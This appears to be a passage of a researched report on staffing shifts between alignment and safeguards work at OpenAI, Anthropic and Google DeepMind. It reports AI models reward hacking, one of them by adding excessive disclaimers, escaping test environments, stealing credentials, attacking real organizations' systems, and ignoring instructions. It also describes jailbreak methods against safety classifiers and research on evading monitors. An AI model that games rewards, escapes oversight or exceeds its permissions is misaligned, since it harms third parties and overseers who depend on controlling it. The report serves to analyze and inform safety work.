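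Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. On either account, alignment work lost three people, and the size of that loss depends on how many people did that work. Roughly 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in 2026, and three is 1.5% of that number. Daniel Kokotajlo counted 16 AGI safety staff in August 2024. Three people would be almost a fifth of a group that small, but OpenAI had been hiring since then.

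The three researchers were part of that hiring, having joined in 2025 or later, well after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment. Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute and had interned at OpenAI in 2019. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, and Korbak had earlier worked on alignment at Anthropic. OpenAI had therefore replaced at least some of the alignment researchers it lost in 2024.

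The dismissals could also affect people who stayed. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise safety concerns. His account is secondhand and comes from one side of a dispute, but the fear would be reasonable if staff did not know which conduct had led to the three dismissals. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they encouraged critical debate and would forgive mistakes made in good faith. They also said that the company was still investing "significant resources" in monitorability research.

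### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned at about the same time and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, where he called OpenAI's culture broken. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), TechCrunch reported no connection between his exit and the dismissals, and OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

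Press reports disagree about Robinson's job. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of Safety Systems, a post Heidecke held until July and Jain held after him. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as safety transparency lead, which fits his own description of his work. He led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches.

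When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone who had to understand every safety team's work well enough to describe it to the public. He had trained as a lawyer and joined OpenAI to run policy planning, so his exit did not reduce the number of alignment researchers.

Robinson's criticism also differs from that of Jan Leike, who complained in 2024 that his team lacked computing power. In an interview quoted by thezvi, Robinson said, "It's not that we haven't got the resources", and called alignment a science problem that researchers do not know how to solve. He had just resigned in protest and had little reason to protect OpenAI on this point, so his remark is some evidence that a shortage of resources was not the main obstacle to alignment work in 2026. But he was not an alignment researcher and may not have seen how the company divided its computing power.

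### Changes after October

Aleksander Madry, the first head of Preparedness, returned to OpenAI later in October. He had left in May 2026 to work on making AI more useful, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). He wrote that AI progress had since entered a different phase, in which safety had to become a central priority.

Madry returned to a different job, in which he was to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki said he had asked Madry back to study the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. The work is closer to strategy than to alignment research, and it isn't clear whether Madry has a team or any formal link to Glaese.

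OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new procedures that require a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before OpenAI releases it to customers. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests their isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

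These procedures create work for both fields. Alignment researchers have to measure a model's behavior earlier and more often. Other staff have to monitor models inside the company, including every deployment in which a model uses tools. OpenAI wrote that it relied heavily on isolation and security during research because it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Its spending on containment could therefore grow faster than on alignment research, but the company did not say how many people work on either.

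### Integrated or separate?

When Chen announced the merger, he told Wired that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and should influence decisions about them earlier.

The November procedures partly deliver what Chen promised, since safety staff now review models during the research stage. But OpenAI presented them as a response to the Hugging Face attack. A separate safety department could have carried out the same reviews if it had access to models in training, so the procedures are stronger evidence for giving safety staff early access than for putting safety and research under one manager.

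The usual argument for a separate safety team is that somebody must be able to oppose the people building the model. In August, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* called an independent team a counterweight to those who want models to be smarter and faster. The people who left OpenAI that autumn wanted a similar check but proposed other ways to get it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to give outside auditors lasting access and to set clear rules for how employees may work with them, but did not ask for a separate safety department. Robinson wanted layers of redundancy like those of a nuclear plant, and more staff with safety experience from other industries.

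The dispute over METR's access shows what they were worried about. According to OpenAI, Glaese wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak argued internally that METR would get too little access to investigate properly. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry. As head of both research and safety, Glaese had to protect research secrets while supporting a safety investigation. A separate head of safety might have pushed harder for METR's access, but any executive would have had some reason to guard designs that competitors wanted.

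OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence to the contrary. The company held the model back that autumn after finding that it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to AFP. OpenAI thus withheld a major release because of an alignment failure even though its safety teams reported to a research executive. However, it made that decision under heavy public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and it has not said whether the objection came from Glaese's teams or from someone above them.

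## The expansion of Anthropic's Safeguards organization

No public source names an alignment researcher who moved to safeguards work during OpenAI's reorganizations. Such moves are easier to check for at Anthropic, which started a Safeguards Research Team in February 2025 and published the names of all ten members. Their earlier papers give some idea of what they worked on. The team works alongside a much larger Safeguards organization, which began as Anthropic's trust-and-safety team.

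### From Trust and Safety to Safeguards

An archived version of Anthropic's Usage Policy gives the Trust and Safety team the job of detecting violations. By February 27, 2025, Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gave the same job, in nearly the same words, to the "Safeguards Team".

Vinay Rao's career also suggests that Anthropic renamed an existing team, which would not by itself have added anyone to safeguards work. The Org's directory entry, *Vinay Rao*, lists him as head of trust and safety from September 2023. Tech Policy Press' contributor biography, also titled *Vinay Rao*, calls him Anthropic's former head of Safeguards.

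Dave Orr came from Google DeepMind to lead Safeguards after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Stanford Law School's *David Orr* lists a David Orr, apparently the same person, as director of engineering for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Orr wrote that he had worked on similar problems in his old job, though the change of title could suggest a move from alignment to safeguards.

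The heads of two Safeguards groups had previously policed online platforms. Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations, had led policy and enforcement teams at YouTube, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, had built the trust-and-safety organization at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. Klein's team investigates serious misuse and looks for new ways to evade Anthropic's protections.

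By August 2025, when Anthropic described the organization in detail, Safeguards staff wrote policy, advised the teams that train Claude, tested new models and enforced the rules on live traffic. For example, before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the staff found that spammers could use it to produce and spread more spam. They built new ways to detect this and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts. Safeguards employed experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and few of those jobs required an alignment researcher.

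Anthropic has not published the organization's size, but it does report how many accounts it bans. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 and, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, an increase of about a third. Staff may not have grown at the same rate, because software finds many of the violations and the later page mentions more policies that can lead to a ban. Official team sizes would also leave out temporary loans of staff, such as the 150 engineers Anthropic reassigned in 2026.

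### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's best-documented safeguards project is Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training. The researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because a novice would need reliable help with most of the many steps in making a weapon.

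*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair of classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other scores Claude's answer as Claude writes it and cuts the answer off if the score passes a set limit.

The researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. It allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then writes questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some with known jailbreaks, and train Claude models to tell the two kinds apart. If a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

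Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. They invited 405 people to attack the first, a prototype, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get the model to answer ten questions about weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

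The second version was practical because it raised the share of conversations Claude refused by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In tests with automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, it reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% without classifiers to less than 5%.

These percentages don't measure how much real misuse the classifiers prevented. The researchers had chosen attacks that worked on a model without refusal training, which helps explain the high starting figure. Claude's ordinary safety training let through about 14% of a sample of prompts from the human attackers, and the prototype's classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Another limitation of the 2025 paper is that people had attacked only the version that was too strict to use.

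### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked people to attack a system of the older design with a low refusal rate, using eight questions. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. Four of these were jailbreaks that got the system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. These four took an average of 27 hours to find.

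Some attacks worked because the output classifier received Claude's answer without the question. For example, a user might ask for the recipe for "winter's breath", made from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer alone reads like a riddle, but the prompt makes clear that it describes how to make hydrochloric acid.

The researchers built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to bypass but took about 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, they added a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a more compute-intensive second stage. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the signals Claude already produces internally as it writes.

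| | Prototype, 2025 | Practical version, 2025 | Final system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic refused or flagged | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Computing cost | Not stated | 23.7% on top of the model's own | Over 40 times less than the exchange classifier |
| Attacks by people | Over 3,000 hours | None in the 2025 paper | Over 1,700 hours |
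| Universal jailbreak found | No | Not tested by people | No |

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the older design, so the final system should need less than 1/25 of the compute that the older design did. This could indirectly help alignment research, because a lab that needs less compute to run classifiers on every conversation has more for other work.

The classifiers still have weaknesses. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had attacked its biological-weapons classifiers for rewards. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated attacker matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases. It took one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now test its protections with much less human labor.

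### The Safeguards Research Team

Anthropic announced the Safeguards Research Team just after it released the first classifiers paper. Mrinank Sharma led the team, which was to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming of Anthropic's own models, and monitoring for misuse and misalignment. The larger Safeguards organization would give the researchers quick feedback on whether their methods worked in real products. The team's work combined alignment and safeguards, though its first big project was clearly a safeguard.

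The table shows what each of the ten published on jailbreaks in 2024, going by the first paper's bibliography, and whether they co-wrote the two classifiers papers.

| Member | Jailbreak papers in 2024 | First classifiers paper | Second classifiers paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma (leader) | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Erik Jones | 1 | No | No |
| Meg Tong | 1 | Yes | No |
| Jerry Wei | None listed | Yes | Yes |
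| Euan Ong | None listed | Yes | No |
| Alwin Peng | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Ted Sumers | None listed | Yes | No |
| Taesung Lee | None listed | Yes | No |
| Giulio Zhou | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Scott Goodfriend | None listed | Yes | No |

Nine of the ten had already worked on the classifiers, so Anthropic mostly gave a name and a leader to an existing group. At least four had published on jailbreaks before that work. Few people, if any, therefore moved from alignment to safeguards work as a result of the announcement, although some could have changed fields earlier.

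Sharma changed topics, at least in part. He joined Anthropic in August 2023, and his farewell letter listed research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Mrinank Sharma Resigns After Public ‘World In Peril’ Warning*. Sycophancy research is alignment research, and Anthropic's Alignment Science blog lists an October 2023 paper on it. By April 2024 he had co-authored research on jailbreaks, and in 2025 he was running a safeguards team.

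He is the clearest known example at OpenAI or Anthropic of an alignment researcher taking up safeguards work. But he made the change at least ten months before the team existed, and he kept working on alignment questions. His letter also mentioned a recent study of how AI assistants can distort people's judgment.

The count of one is a minimum, because a bibliography on jailbreaks can leave out alignment papers, and other members had probably written some too. A better test would compare everything each of the ten had published by February 2025 with their later work.

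Some alignment leaders helped build the classifiers without joining the team. Ethan Perez supervised the early stages, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported Sharma in the later ones. Perez's own team works on both alignment and safeguards. MATS's *Ethan Perez* describes its subjects as resistance to attacks and AI control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. The time this work took away from alignment research would not appear in staff counts.

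The classifiers work also expanded beyond the original group. The 2026 paper lists 29 authors, of whom only four were among the ten named members and 15 were not listed on the first paper. The author list doesn't show where the additional contributors came from, but it is consistent with a growing organization.

### Does safeguards work help with misalignment?

In a public job advertisement, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, Orr sought machine-learning experts to build classifiers and probes for dangerous content, and he did not require safety experience. Under the advertisement, Anthropic's critics and staff argued about how much alignment loses when a researcher moves to safeguards. The loss is smaller if safeguards research also helps to control misaligned models.

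One commenter replied that most people able to do this job could do more good elsewhere, for instance by working on misalignment. The commenter thought misuse was less dangerous than misalignment and closer to being solved. Protecting Claude would also prevent only a small part of misuse, because people could use other companies' models, stolen models, or models anyone can download, which the commenter estimated were 6 to 12 months behind the best. A solution to misalignment found at Anthropic, by contrast, might make several companies' models safer.

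Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but said that good protections at one company put pressure on others to match them. He had seen this at Google DeepMind, where Anthropic's choices had influenced his work. He also said Anthropic planned to keep publishing its safeguards research. Other labs could use publications such as the 2026 classifiers paper, which explains how the system works and how attackers got around earlier versions.

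The strongest defense of the job came from a commenter who cared mainly about misalignment and thought the technical methods and policies developed for safeguards might also apply to that problem. The commenter thought a safeguards researcher who deliberately aimed for this might do about as much good as someone on the alignment team, but still advised people worried about misalignment to choose the alignment team by default.

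Alignment and safeguards work share some methods. In April 2024 Anthropic's alignment researchers used probes to detect when a model deliberately trained with a hidden flaw was about to behave dangerously. Less than two years later, a probe became the classifiers' first check for harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues also thought they could adapt their classifiers to detect misaligned behavior by rewriting the constitution.

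Adapting misuse monitoring to detect misalignment would be hard. A recipe for a nerve agent looks dangerous to anyone who knows chemistry, but a misaligned model trying to sabotage a company might write a program with one subtle flaw, which a monitor would have to distinguish from an honest mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers studied how someone could tamper with a classifier's training data to leave a secret way around it. In May they published a set of records of model behavior designed to slip past the best monitors. Both projects suggest that monitoring for misuse is a useful start on monitoring for misalignment, but that much of the hard work remains.

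### Alignment research over the same years

Anthropic's alignment work grew too. In early 2024 the company started an Alignment Stress-Testing team, with three members at first, to look for ways its own alignment methods could fail. Leike joined from OpenAI that May. According to Fortune (2024), he wrote that he wanted to continue "the superalignment mission" with a new team. The team would work on supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check, on weak-to-strong generalization and on automating alignment research.

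In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported on AI agents that proposed ideas and ran experiments on weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic said the agents did better than human researchers. This work is close to the original plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team, so some of what OpenAI gave up when it closed that team continued at Anthropic.

Anthropic's alignment blog, a rough measure of its alignment output, lists 11 items for 2024 and 37 for 2025. Growth may have leveled off since then, because the blog lists 21 items for January to July 2025 and 19 for the same months of 2026. These counts can't be converted into a number of researchers, since they include announcements, short notes and some safeguards research, such as Constitutional Classifiers. However, they make it unlikely that Anthropic was reducing its alignment work while Safeguards expanded.

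Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026. She had spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team. In her last year there she led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependence or mental health problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

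Vallone's subject could have placed her in either safeguards or alignment. Anthropic's Safeguards organization has a user well-being team, and the job advertisement *Safeguards Analyst, User Well-being* describes enforcement work, beginning with child safety. An enforcement analyst deals with harmful use after it happens, while an alignment researcher can change how Claude responds. If we count Vallone's earlier work as safeguards, she moved from safeguards to alignment, the opposite of the common story.

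### Sharma's resignation

Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026, and posted his letter to colleagues on X, where it drew about a million views. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* took this as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and compared Sharma's exit with the earlier departures from OpenAI. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), an opinion piece, read it as a lament rather than an accusation. The second reading is closer to the published lines, which describe a problem inside the company but don't name a decision, product or manager. Jan Leike's posts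 of May 2024 were more specific, saying that his team at OpenAI had struggled to get computing power.

The resignation is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic changed how it divided its staff. If commercial pressure was behind Sharma's complaint, it was affecting a team that mainly did safeguards work, which doesn't fit a simple story in which safeguards gained at alignment's expense.

Some coverage also made the loss look larger than it was. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's headline, *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, could suggest that Sharma ran all of Safeguards, although the article identified his team correctly. He led the research team, which had ten members when it started, and Orr led the wider organization.

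### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what AI systems can do, into the new Anthropic Institute. The Institute also includes the Societal Impacts and Economic Research teams. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark runs the Institute as head of public benefit. Its purpose is to tell the public what Anthropic learns about the effects of powerful AI and to work with outsiders on the risks.

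The move gave the Frontier Red Team a new reporting line and colleagues who study jobs and society. Anthropic said it would expand all three teams, so the move does not look like a cut. But it could change what the testers work on. A team whose job is to inform the public may choose tests that show outsiders where AI is heading, while a team that serves product launches has to find out whether a particular model is safe to release.

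In 2025 Anthropic's Safeguards organization was already working with government and industry partners to test whether new models gave extra help with cyberattacks and weapons, so it had staff who could do release testing. It is unclear which staff took over any release tests from the Frontier Red Team.

The team's tests serve both safeguards and alignment, so moving the team could look like a cut to whichever field an observer had counted the testers under, even if all of them kept doing the same work.

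### Separate goals for safeguards and alignment

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists some of the company's main safety goals, treats security, safeguards, alignment and policy as separate areas. As of October 19, 2026, the safeguards goal was to investigate attacks with little or no human involvement by January 1, 2027, beginning with possible cyberattacks. Another goal, which spanned several areas, was to keep complete records of Anthropic's internal AI development and have AI search them for threatening behavior by employees and models.

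On the same day, Anthropic retired its alignment goal in its existing form, which had been to uphold Claude's constitution. This constitution describes how Claude should behave and is separate from the list used for the classifiers. Anthropic said it needed more time to work out which alignment goals were most effective, so for the moment only safeguards had a target with a date.

Anthropic had met much of the old goal, so this change may not be the shift from alignment to safeguards that critics describe. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and it now scored new models on how well they followed it. It had also checked samples of training data for conflicts with the constitution, but it stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing the existing reviews had missed.

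Anthropic had planned to test its arguments that Claude is aligned by trying them on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. According to the update, it did this, but "not as extensively as we had intended". The company gave no reason. Possible explanations include a shortage of researchers and a change of plan.

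## Anthropic's temporary reassignment of engineers in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic began temporarily reassigning staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security and safeguards work. This is the clearest case of temporary reassignment at any of the three labs. It also tests whether a lab has to take people from alignment research to do more security and safeguards work.

### Who moved

Anthropic described the reassignment nearly five months after it began, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31. According to the post, the security team started a company-wide effort in early April to harden the company's defenses, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pre-training or reinforcement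 learning (training that rewards a model for good results on tasks) to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* mentions only researchers from pre-training, but the company's post also includes those from reinforcement learning.

The reassignments had no fixed end date. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before going back to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer, after perhaps two or three months. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, but it did list what the effort achieved. For example, fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to customer data or to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and its computing clusters now blocked outgoing traffic by default.

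By this account, none of the 150 product engineers went to safeguards. Some may not have done safety work, since reliability mostly means keeping a service running. An Axios newsletter that spring described two months of trouble at Anthropic with product quality, security and capacity, so the company had commercial reasons to want more engineers on reliability.

### The freeze on training environments

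Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. An environment is a practice task and the software that scores the model's attempts.

A training environment might ask a model to repair a program and reward it if every test passes. If one of the tests is broken and no honest repair can pass it, the model can earn the reward only by tampering with the test. If it succeeds, the training makes it more likely to cheat on other tasks. Fixing the broken test is ordinary software maintenance, but it is also alignment work because it changes what the model learns to do.

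Anthropic had seen problems in its training before April. In February it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, which had learned to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model exploited one reward, meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers. By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in a fraction of its training runs, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

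During the freeze, specialist teams rebuilt the underlying software while the people who had built the environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations, so not all of these environments would have taught a model to cheat. The checks also missed some bad environments, in some cases because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

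Anthropic's alignment researchers later tested how much harm such environments can do by training a version of Claude on 80 production environments that they knew to be vulnerable to cheating (Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid et al., *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. It had never made an unauthorized attack in the same tests before this training. After the training, it still appeared aligned in tests without a clear scoring system, so a lab could easily miss the misalignment.

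This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause severe misalignment, but it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary training run, because the researchers used only environments they knew a model could cheat in.

For about a month, the people who repaired their own environments were doing alignment work, although staff counts would still have listed them under model development.

### The incidents Anthropic found in July

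On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing about 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third organization and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

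The earliest of these three incidents happened in April. In August Anthropic found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. It announced the discovery on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems |
| February | Anthropic undoes three days of Mythos Preview training |
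| Early April | The staff reassignment begins |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to training environments; the earliest of the three incidents reported in July takes place |
| Early summer | Most reassigned teams have met their exit criteria |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic finds three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| August 31 | Anthropic describes the reassignment in public |

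The incidents cannot have prompted the reassignment if Anthropic learned of them when it says it did. The January break-in came before the reassignment, but the company did not discover it for seven months. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had known about the misconfiguration before the July review. The spring effort supports this account. Anthropic admitted that the work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run with outside partners, which a company responding to the break-ins would probably have examined first.

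Outsiders still have only Anthropic's account of when it found out. In a letter to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, the US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. He wrote that Anthropic had not answered this question when he first asked it in August. The question was reasonable, because in late May a team at OpenAI had seen its agents communicating without authorization and had not escalated the matter. But there is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic saw a similar warning.

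Some news reports got the order of events wrong. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" 150 product engineers, as though the move were a new response to the July incidents. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* gave the correct starting month but mentioned the move alongside Anthropic's responses to the incidents. Readers could easily have concluded that Anthropic moved the engineers to security work because of the break-ins.

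### Why Anthropic acted in April

Anthropic said it reassigned the engineers because its security exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's use of AI agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring, and it was adding infrastructure too quickly for a security effort of fixed size to keep up.

The worry about Mythos soon looked justified. On April 22, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The security effort had begun before the report came out, so the report can't have prompted it, but it may have added to the staff's work.

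Anthropic gave these reasons after the July incidents became public, when it had an interest in showing that it had already been improving its security. The reasons are still plausible, because none requires the company to have known about the break-ins.

### What the incidents changed

The incidents could affect staffing only after July, and Anthropic changed its view of what kind of work they required within weeks. On July 30, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If so, the remedy would mostly be better-isolated test environments, which security engineers could build.

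By September Anthropic had concluded that its models had also been misaligned, acting recklessly and interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In one experiment, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

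Better isolation would not correct the biased reasoning, so the incidents created work for alignment researchers as well as security staff. Repairing the faulty environments may not be enough either. The researchers found no single cause for the reasoning, and it did not become more common during training, which suggests that models did not learn it directly from the environments. Adding environments designed for alignment training reduced it.

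After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, so the investigation needed fewer staff than its size would suggest.

Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents. This was separate from the April freeze, which had stopped changes to environments. The company used the pause to build a classifier to detect escape attempts, and most of the training had resumed by August 31. It did not announce another transfer of staff then.

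### A second round of moves

Anthropic reassigned more employees in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in late November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and described changes under way at Anthropic. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running trained models). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

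| | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | About 150 product engineers, and an unknown number of researchers | Dozens, then more than 100 others |
| Where they came from | Product, pre-training and reinforcement learning | Mainly reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference for the first group; not stated for the second |
| Where they went | Engineers to security, reliability and privacy; researchers to safeguards and security | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
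| When they return | After their team meets its exit criteria | Not stated |
| What Anthropic delayed | Most new product features | Pre-training of its next model |

The two rounds may overlap, because the "dozens" could include researchers who had moved in the spring. It is also unclear whether the autumn moves were temporary.

Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision to delay the next model. The July break-ins could still have contributed indirectly, since Anthropic wrote in August that they made better cybersecurity defenses more urgent than it had believed.

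The delay pushed the start of pre-training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic used the extra six weeks to move staff and make technical changes. Model development therefore absorbed much of the disruption from the autumn moves, as product development had in the spring.

### Did alignment research lose anyone?

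Anthropic did not name alignment research as a source of staff in either round, and in the autumn it named alignment as a destination. If some of those employees joined alignment projects, they moved into alignment work, whereas the common story is that staff are moved out of it. The case is good evidence that a lab can do more protective work without having fewer alignment researchers, if it is willing to delay products or new models.

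It is weaker evidence that alignment research was unaffected. The spring effort could take priority over research, and Anthropic did not say that alignment projects were exempt. Some of the borrowed researchers may also have been doing alignment work, because developers use reinforcement learning to shape a model's conduct as well as its skills. Lending out someone who was training Claude to be honest would have taken effort away from alignment, even if their official job was in reinforcement learning.

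The researchers Anthropic temporarily moved to safeguards and security in the spring could have gone to alignment instead. People who know how to train large models have much of the background that alignment research requires, while most product engineers would need to learn it. The number of researchers moved, which Anthropic has not published, therefore matters more to alignment than the 150 engineers do.

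The company also has not said how it divided the autumn group between alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The headline of Mathur's article calls all of it "safety work", but neither security nor safeguards work makes Claude less likely to act recklessly. Security work can limit the damage if Claude does. For example, blocking outgoing traffic from a cluster hinders both a thief and a model trying to reach the internet. If most of the 100 or more employees went to security, alignment and safeguards could both have gained very few people.

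## The AI Safety and Alignment organization at Google DeepMind

Since early 2024, Google DeepMind has kept its long-term alignment researchers in the same organization as the staff who do safety training for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The balance of work there can change without a reorganization that outsiders would notice, so the best evidence of a shift is what the researchers say they work on.

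### From the 2023 merger to a new organization

DeepMind had worked on AGI safety since 2016, and it had at least two teams doing so before Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023. The Alignment team studied how to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment team worked on cases where people would struggle to tell whether a system was doing what they wanted, for example because its answer contained an error too subtle to notice.

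The merger put both teams in a much larger laboratory under Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Some people in the AI safety field wondered whether this would sideline the teams. They don't seem to have shrunk, since the team that grew out of them reported expanding that year.

In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced an organization called AI Safety and Alignment. According to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024), it combined existing teams with a new AGI safety team, which would work alongside the Scalable Alignment team in London. Its leader was Anca Dragan, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at the self-driving car company Waymo and kept her laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. That month, the British government's AI Safety Institute announced that it had recruited Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind (UKTN,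 2024).

The organization was also responsible for more immediate problems, such as preventing Gemini from giving misleading medical advice or amplifying bias. This work concerns how the model itself behaves, like the personality work of OpenAI's Model Behavior team, so an alignment researcher who moved to it would still be doing alignment, but on a more immediate problem.

### How emphasis can change under one roof

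By August 2024, the Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams had become one AGI Safety and Alignment team. Dragan's organization also included Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for current models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on aligning models with people who hold different values. Google's responsibility teams, which moved into DeepMind in 2024 and out in 2026, were separate from Dragan's organization.

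Dragan could, for example, arrange on her own for five AGI researchers to spend three months helping Gemini Safety prepare a launch, without changing anyone's title or team. At a company with separate alignment and safeguards departments, two executives would probably have to agree on the loan.

The work can also change without an instruction from management. Members of the AGI team said in 2024 that there was no sharp line between their projects and Gemini Safety's. In early 2025 Rohin Shah, one of the team's leaders, wrote that researchers could generally choose their own projects if they persuaded him that the work would help and found enough collaborators. He guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up.

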